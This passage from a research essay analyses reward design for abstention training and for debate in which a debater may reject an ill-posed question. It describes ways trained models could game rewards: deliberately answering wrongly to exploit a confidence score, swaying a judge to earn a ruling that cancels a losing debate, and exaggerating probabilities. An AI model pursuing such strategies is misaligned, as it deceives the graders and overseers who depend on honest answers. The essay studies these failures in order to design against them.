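where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. It earns 0.79 on average if it reports 70%, 0.75 if it reports 50% and 0.70 if it reports 100%, so it does best by reporting its true chance.

On its own, this rule can reward a model for giving a wrong answer on purpose. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 points on average by making an honest attempt and reporting 30%. It would earn the full 1 point if it deliberately gave a wrong answer and reported 0%. Che and colleagues therefore add a separate reward for correct answers, and prove that it must be worth more than 1 point to remove this incentive on every question. With the 2 points they used, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate mistake still earns 1.

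This arrangement avoids the collapse because the model never stops answering. If it reports near-zero confidence on questions it often gets right, each correct answer produces a large correction. The pressure to report accurately doesn't weaken as the reported confidence approaches zero, whereas the pressure to answer weakens as a model learns to abstain. The developer can also change the threshold later without retraining the model.

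Three runs on the 1.5B model used the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. The proportion of answers shown rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the reports became more accurate. The single 7B run ended with 98% of answers shown and 94% accuracy.

The researchers measured the models' confidence with a simple trained readout of their internal state, not from what the models wrote. It is therefore unclear whether the method would work with written confidence, which can reflect how firmly a model has committed to an answer more than whether the answer is right. The guarantee that honest reporting gets the highest reward also assumes reliable automatic grading, and it may fail if a model acting as grader sometimes gives credit for a vague, hedged answer.

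Two other experiments support having something other than the answering model decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy alone and then fitted a separate confidence estimator to their internal states. When these systems answered as many questions as TruthRL did, their error rate was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons and averaged 1.5 percentage points lower across all 27. Most of the advantage came from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model in the experiment.

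Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to decide which answers from an unchanged model to show. On TriviaQA, it showed more answers than a simple confidence filter (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of those were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). It did worse on a second dataset, where it scored lower on average than always abstaining would have. The researchers had set its confidence levels using TriviaQA, and a system that judges its own reliability well on one kind of question may not on another.

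### Reconciling the successes with the collapses

Che and colleagues consider the good results from TruthRL and TIAR consistent with their theory. Both methods set λ to 1, so there was no harsher penalty for normalisation to remove. The training data also may not have met the first condition for collapse, because carefully selected questions, or questions supplied with relevant documents, can raise a model's accuracy enough that answering everything gains points. When answering everything loses points, a rising average reward is not evidence that training has succeeded.

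Setting λ at 1 is not enough to prevent a collapse. With the standard ternary reward, Llama abstained on every question in one of the runs by Gao and colleagues, and Granite abstained on 78% of the exam questions. Before training, each model got fewer than half of its questions right, which fits the explanation about training data better than the explanation about λ.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain how often models abstain either. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions with the same ternary reward. Gao and colleagues' model answered 17% of the test questions. Zhang and colleagues' model answered about 51%, and almost 60% of those answers were correct. Zhang and colleagues had the model reason before answering, and the teams also used different training samples and settings. Neither paper shows which difference mattered. The proof doesn't settle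 this because it covers simplified models. The language models that Che and colleagues tested don't settle it either, because they had to choose between answering and refusing with their first token and couldn't abstain in their own words at any point in a response.

A developer can find out which outcome a training run is producing by holding out questions that the model gets right when it has to answer, and measuring throughout training how often it still chooses to answer them. The average reward and a fall in the number of wrong answers aren't enough to identify the outcome.

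## Which lessons from abstention training carry over to debate

Answering "I don't know" and rejecting a debate question both let a model avoid an answer that would probably score badly. In both cases, the designers set the penalty for not answering, and that penalty determines how confident the model must be to answer instead.

| | Abstention training | Debate with question rejection |
|---|---|---|
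| Cautious move | "I don't know" | "The question has no proper answer" |
| Risky move | Answering | Arguing the merits |
| Value of the cautious move | Usually fixed at 0 | Depends on the judge's ruling |
| What decides the reward | An answer key | A judge, whom debaters can persuade |
| What the cautious move describes | The speaker | The question |
| Who gains by objecting to it | Nobody | The opponent |

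No published experiment seems to have trained debaters with a reward for rejecting the question, so the comparison rests mostly on inference.

"I don't know" is hard to prove false, because doing so requires evidence about the model's own abilities. When a model instead rejects a question as confused, its claim is false if the question is sound. A judge who can tell valid rejections from false ones can therefore penalise only the false ones.

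Abstention training and debate both rely on fallible graders, but a debate judge has a harder task. In the training by Pan and colleagues, a small language model graded each response using a reference answer. A similar grader used in their tests had matched human annotators 82.3% of the time. A debate judge has no reference answer, and one of the debaters gains by misleading it.

Learning to admit ignorance may also affect how a model treats defective questions. Pan and colleagues trained only on questions with reference answers, then tested on questions that included some with false premises and some with missing context. On the false-premise questions, their Llama model scored higher than the versions trained by other methods. But the score measured whether a model abstained on the right questions, so a model could score well without identifying any defect.

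### Could self-play collapse into constant rejection?

Che and colleagues identified three conditions for a model to collapse into constant abstention. The first is that answering everything loses points on average. In a zero-sum debate, however, a model that plays both sides averages exactly 0 by arguing the merits, and rejecting has no fixed value. The condition therefore has to compare rejecting every question with arguing every question.

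Suppose 13% of questions are ill-posed, and judges uphold 80% of rejections of ill-posed questions (a = 0.8) and 20% of rejections of sound ones (b = 0.2). If a debater gains r = 0.5 for an upheld rejection and loses c = 1.5 for a failed one, rejecting every question averages about -0.94, much worse than 0. Under the lenient rules, which don't penalize failed rejections, rejecting sound questions first also averages 0 over both sides.

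An average across roles can hide a problem in one of them. If a solver is usually right, its critic might win only a quarter of the debates and average -0.5. Under the lenient rules, always rejecting first would raise the critic's average on sound questions to -0.4. The first condition then holds for the critic, which knows its role from its prompt. The stricter penalty prevents this, since -0.94 is also worse than -0.5.

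The second condition is that decisions on different questions depend on a shared internal signal. This probably holds in debate, and the signal may also be shared across roles. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as solver and critic, and they warn that training it in one role may interfere with what it learns in the other. A habit of rejecting questions as the critic could therefore spread to the model's opening answers as the solver.

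The third condition is that the model chooses between answering and abstaining during training. Debate meets this condition whenever the rules let a debater choose to reject the question. However, a debater might reject a question halfway through a speech, a case that neither the proof nor the experiments by Che and colleagues cover.

A debater therefore seems most likely to reject every question when its role usually loses and the rules penalize failed rejections only lightly. A judge that upholds most false rejections would also make this likely.

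### The opposite collapse

A penalty large enough to prevent constant rejection could stop debaters from rejecting anything. All three conditions can hold with the moves reversed: rejecting every question loses points on average, the decisions share a signal, and rejection is an action. Debaters that often lose points for rejecting sound questions could then learn to avoid valid rejections too.

The rewards make this hard to undo. A valid rejection earns an evenly matched debater only 0.1 more than arguing the merits, while a false one lowers its reward by 1.1. If the model rejects ill-posed questions once in 10,000 attempts, the average push towards rejecting them more often is about 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.00001.

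The usual stabilisers would probably not help. In abstention training, the KL penalty pulls the model towards its original habit of answering, but too weakly. An ordinary model asked to debate seldom rejects the question, so in debate training the penalty would discourage rejection. Che and colleagues show that a bonus for varied behaviour fades along with the reward signal. Discarding groups of identical responses and sampling new ones doesn't help either, because the expected learning per response stays the same.

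Adding more ill-posed questions isn't enough. Even if half the questions were ill-posed, a debater that couldn't tell which would lose 0.5 on average by rejecting every question. It would be better to teach the model to recognise defects first, using examples of valid rejections, and then introduce the debate reward. The designers would still need to check whether debaters had stopped rejecting questions, since debates without rejections look normal.

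Group normalisation can erase the penalty for a wrong answer, but in debate it could make a false rejection less attractive. Suppose a debater has no chance of winning on the merits, and in a group of eight attempts it argues seven times, scoring -1 each time, and rejects the question once. A successful rejection earns r and a failed one loses c. If c is above 1, the rejection's normalised score is about +2.65 when it succeeds and -2.65 when it fails, whatever the values of r and c. The debater then learns to reject only if the chance of success, b, is above 0.5. Without normalisation, an r of 0.5 and a c of 1.5 would encourage it to reject once b passed 0.25. This protection disappears if c is exactly 1, because a failed rejection then scores the same as the other seven attempts and only a successful one gets a nonzero normalised score.

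### Does the opponent remove the danger?

Under the stricter rule, Alice gains 1.1 on average by contesting Bob's rejection of a sound question. A model that keeps agreeing with false rejections therefore misses a large reward, but training can reinforce contesting only if the model sometimes tries it.

The push towards contesting is roughly 1.1 times the probability of contesting times the probability of agreeing. It is 0.275 when the model contests half the time, 0.011 when it contests once in 100, and 0.00011 when it contests once in 10,000. The opponent's incentive should prevent constant rejection if contesting is common at the start. If the model has almost stopped contesting, the incentive still favours recovery, but recovery could take a very long time.

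The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained tended to concede early in training, but the reward for attacking corrected this. That gives some reason for optimism, but the critic was attacking answers, and nobody has tested whether the same would happen with rejections.

Alice's gain disappears if b rises above 0.75. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests when an opponent can keep b low. Debate helped there only if the critic classified answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. For rejections, the opponent would have to be better than the judge at recognising sound questions, and the judge would have to check the alleged defect.

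Letting the opponent reply last may help. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with a weakened judge, the judge became more reliable when the solver could answer the critic, and the solver became nearly as accurate as in ordinary debates with the normal judge. In one example, the critic made no specific objection and only urged the judge to examine part of a calculation. The solver replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge agreed. The solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations in its replies. With the normal judge, the extra turn gave no advantage.

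Self-play could also swing between the two extremes. If debaters stop rejecting questions, their opponents get no practice at exposing false rejections, so b may rise until rejecting becomes worthwhile again. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles in their training, but they only compared versions of the two players that were 5% of the run apart, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) recommends updating one debater several times for each update to the other. Designers could adapt this by giving extra updates to the debater that answers rejections, so that it is well practised at answering each new objection. This would be easier with separate models, which would need roughly twice the memory.

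### Can the reward vary with the question?

TIAR, the method from Pan and colleagues, adjusts the score for abstaining by 1 - 2s, where s is the model's success rate when it tries to answer. If there is no answer key, using the debater's win rate in place of s would reward the wrong behaviour.

Suppose Alice and Bob hold eight debates on a sound question, and Alice, who has the right answer, wins seven. Bob's win rate is 1/8, so the formula gives him a bonus of 0.75 for rejecting the question. Alice's is 7/8, so she would lose 0.75 for doing the same. A low success rate in abstention training means the model probably doesn't know the answer, but a low win rate in debate may only mean that the debater is defending the wrong answer.

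Designers could instead reward rejection when the debates split evenly, but two debaters may also split the wins on a sound question that neither understands. The rule would also fail to reward rejecting the Einstein question if one false year won most of the debates because it was easier to argue for.

A third possibility is to ask several frozen copies of the model, before the debate, whether the question has a defect and what it is. If a share u of them name the same defect, the adjustment could be 2u - 1. These copies aren't rewarded for false rejections, but they may all make the same mistake. Gemini 3 Flash rejected most of the true presuppositions about cancer in tests by Wang and colleagues, so using copies of it would probably raise the reward for rejecting many sound questions.

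Designers would need to check any such estimate against questions of known status, so it seems simpler to use those questions to set the reward directly. They should still add the adjustment after normalisation, as TIAR does.

### Reporting a probability instead of rejecting

Che and colleagues avoid the collapse by making the model answer every question and report its confidence. A similar method could work for debate.

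1. Each debater defends an answer throughout the debate.
2. Each also reports d, its probability that the question is ill-posed, without showing it to the judge or the opponent.
3. The judge decides the merits as usual, and a proper scoring rule rewards the report separately.
4. After training, the developer chooses a threshold for d, above which the system tells the user about a possible defect.

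The threshold can depend on how bad each mistake is. If missing a defect is four times as bad as raising a false alarm, the system should warn the user whenever d is above 20%.

Barnes and Christiano explained why debate needs a scoring rule for probabilities. Suppose something is 98% likely, the honest debater says 98%, and the other says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the one who exaggerates wins in 98% of cases. Training debaters to maximise their chance of winning would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

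Their remedy was to measure how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater over the other, and train the debaters to maximise their expected score. A logarithmic rule does this by scoring each debater on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the exaggerating debater gains about 0.02 over the honest one when the event happens and loses about 5.3 when it doesn't, for an average loss of 0.09.

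The choice of scoring rule matters because defects are fairly rare. A debater that reports a 0.01% chance of a defect when the true chance is 2% loses 0.09 points under the logarithmic rule, but only 0.0004 under the Brier rule. The logarithmic rule therefore gives debaters a much stronger reason to take small risks seriously. Designers would have to cap its penalty, though, because a debater that reports exactly zero could otherwise lose an infinite number of points.

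#### Scoring against questions of known status

Suppose Bob has a 10% chance of winning and thinks there is a 5% chance that the question is ill-posed. His expected score on the merits is -0.80 whatever he reports. The Brier rule adds an average of 0.95 if he reports 5% but only 0.23 if he reports 90%, so he does best by reporting honestly. The same is true of a debater that expects to win. Under the final-rejection rule with r = 0.5 and c = 1.5, a hopeless debater would reject the question if it thought the chance that it was ill-posed was at least 8%, while a debater with even odds of winning would reject it only at 92% or more.

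This version also avoids the incentive to make deliberate mistakes, which Che and colleagues had to correct. The score depends on a label fixed in advance, and a debater can't make a sound question ill-posed, so it can't game the score in a similar way.

Reporting the probability of a defect also lets a debater defend an answer without claiming that the question is sound. Bob could report a 90% chance of a defect and still argue that, if there is a proper answer, it is 1935. Barnes and Christiano's protocol already allowed something similar, since debaters could give probabilities that depended on earlier answers.

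This approach has two obvious weaknesses. The designers can cancel the merits reward on questions they know to be ill-posed, but they would still reward false answers on unlabelled ones. The report also leaves out what is wrong with the question, so the system would need to learn to explain the defect separately, perhaps in a second debate that doesn't affect the reward for the report.

#### Scoring against the judge's ruling

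Labels are expensive, so designers may want to score the reports against the judge's ruling on whether the question is ill-posed. A proper scoring rule then rewards the debater for predicting the ruling. Suppose the judge rules "ill-posed" on 80% of ill-posed questions (a = 0.8) and 20% of well-posed ones (b = 0.2). A question with a 5% chance of being ill-posed then has a 23% chance of an "ill-posed" ruling (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23), so Bob should report 23%.

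If a and b were known and stable, the designers could correct for this and recover the original 5%. But suppose Bob can also persuade the judge, raising the chance of an "ill-posed" ruling to 90%. The table gives his expected Brier score for three reports.

| Bob's report | Scored on known status | Scored on an ordinary ruling | Scored on a swayed ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
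| 23% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

The honest report now scores lowest, and Bob's best score rises from 0.82 to 0.91 because he has made the ruling easier to predict. He could gain about as much by persuading the judge that the question was sound. If both debaters are scored this way, both benefit from a predictable ruling, even if it is wrong.

Scoring each debater against the other removes that shared interest but makes persuasion more valuable. If Alice reports 5% and Bob reports 95%, Bob finishes 0.9 ahead of Alice when the judge rules the question ill-posed and 0.9 behind otherwise. He therefore gains on average whenever he can make that ruling more likely than not.

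The incentive is even stronger if an "ill-posed" ruling also cancels the score on the merits. Bob expects to lose 0.80 on the merits, so raising the chance of cancellation from 23% to 90% reduces his expected loss by about 0.54. This gives him back the escape that the report was supposed to remove. The reward should therefore depend on questions already known to be well-posed or ill-posed, mixed in so that the debaters can't recognise them, and not on the judge's rulings.

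### Debaters that already state their uncertainty

Some recent systems ask debaters to express uncertainty about their answers or claims, rather than about the question. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), debaters give a confidence score from 0 to 100 and see one another's scores. They are prompted to examine low-confidence answers further. This makes sense when debaters cooperate, but when they compete before a judge, an honest low score would help the opponent.

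*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) requires such exposure. Each agent must declare the open questions it can't answer, and its opponent targets them in cross-examination. The agent must later resolve them or accept that they limit its position. Declared questions give the opponent something specific to challenge, unlike a hidden probability. But if the rules reward only winning, debaters will have a reason to declare as little as possible.

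*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trained its agents with a reward that combined correctness and confidence. The agents cooperated to find an answer and had no judge to persuade. During training, they stopped engaging with one another's reasoning or confidence and gave only a final answer, so the researchers added a rule of thumb to encourage them to respond to each other. Debaters rewarded mainly for their probability reports might also stop arguing, which is another reason to keep a separate reward for the merits.

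The closest test of letting debaters opt out of an adversarial debate is still the preliminary work by Kenton and colleagues, in which allowing draws did no better than training without a critic. They also report a test of critics that didn't learn during training, and conclude from both results that training the critic alongside the solver is essential. They don't describe how the debaters used the option to draw.
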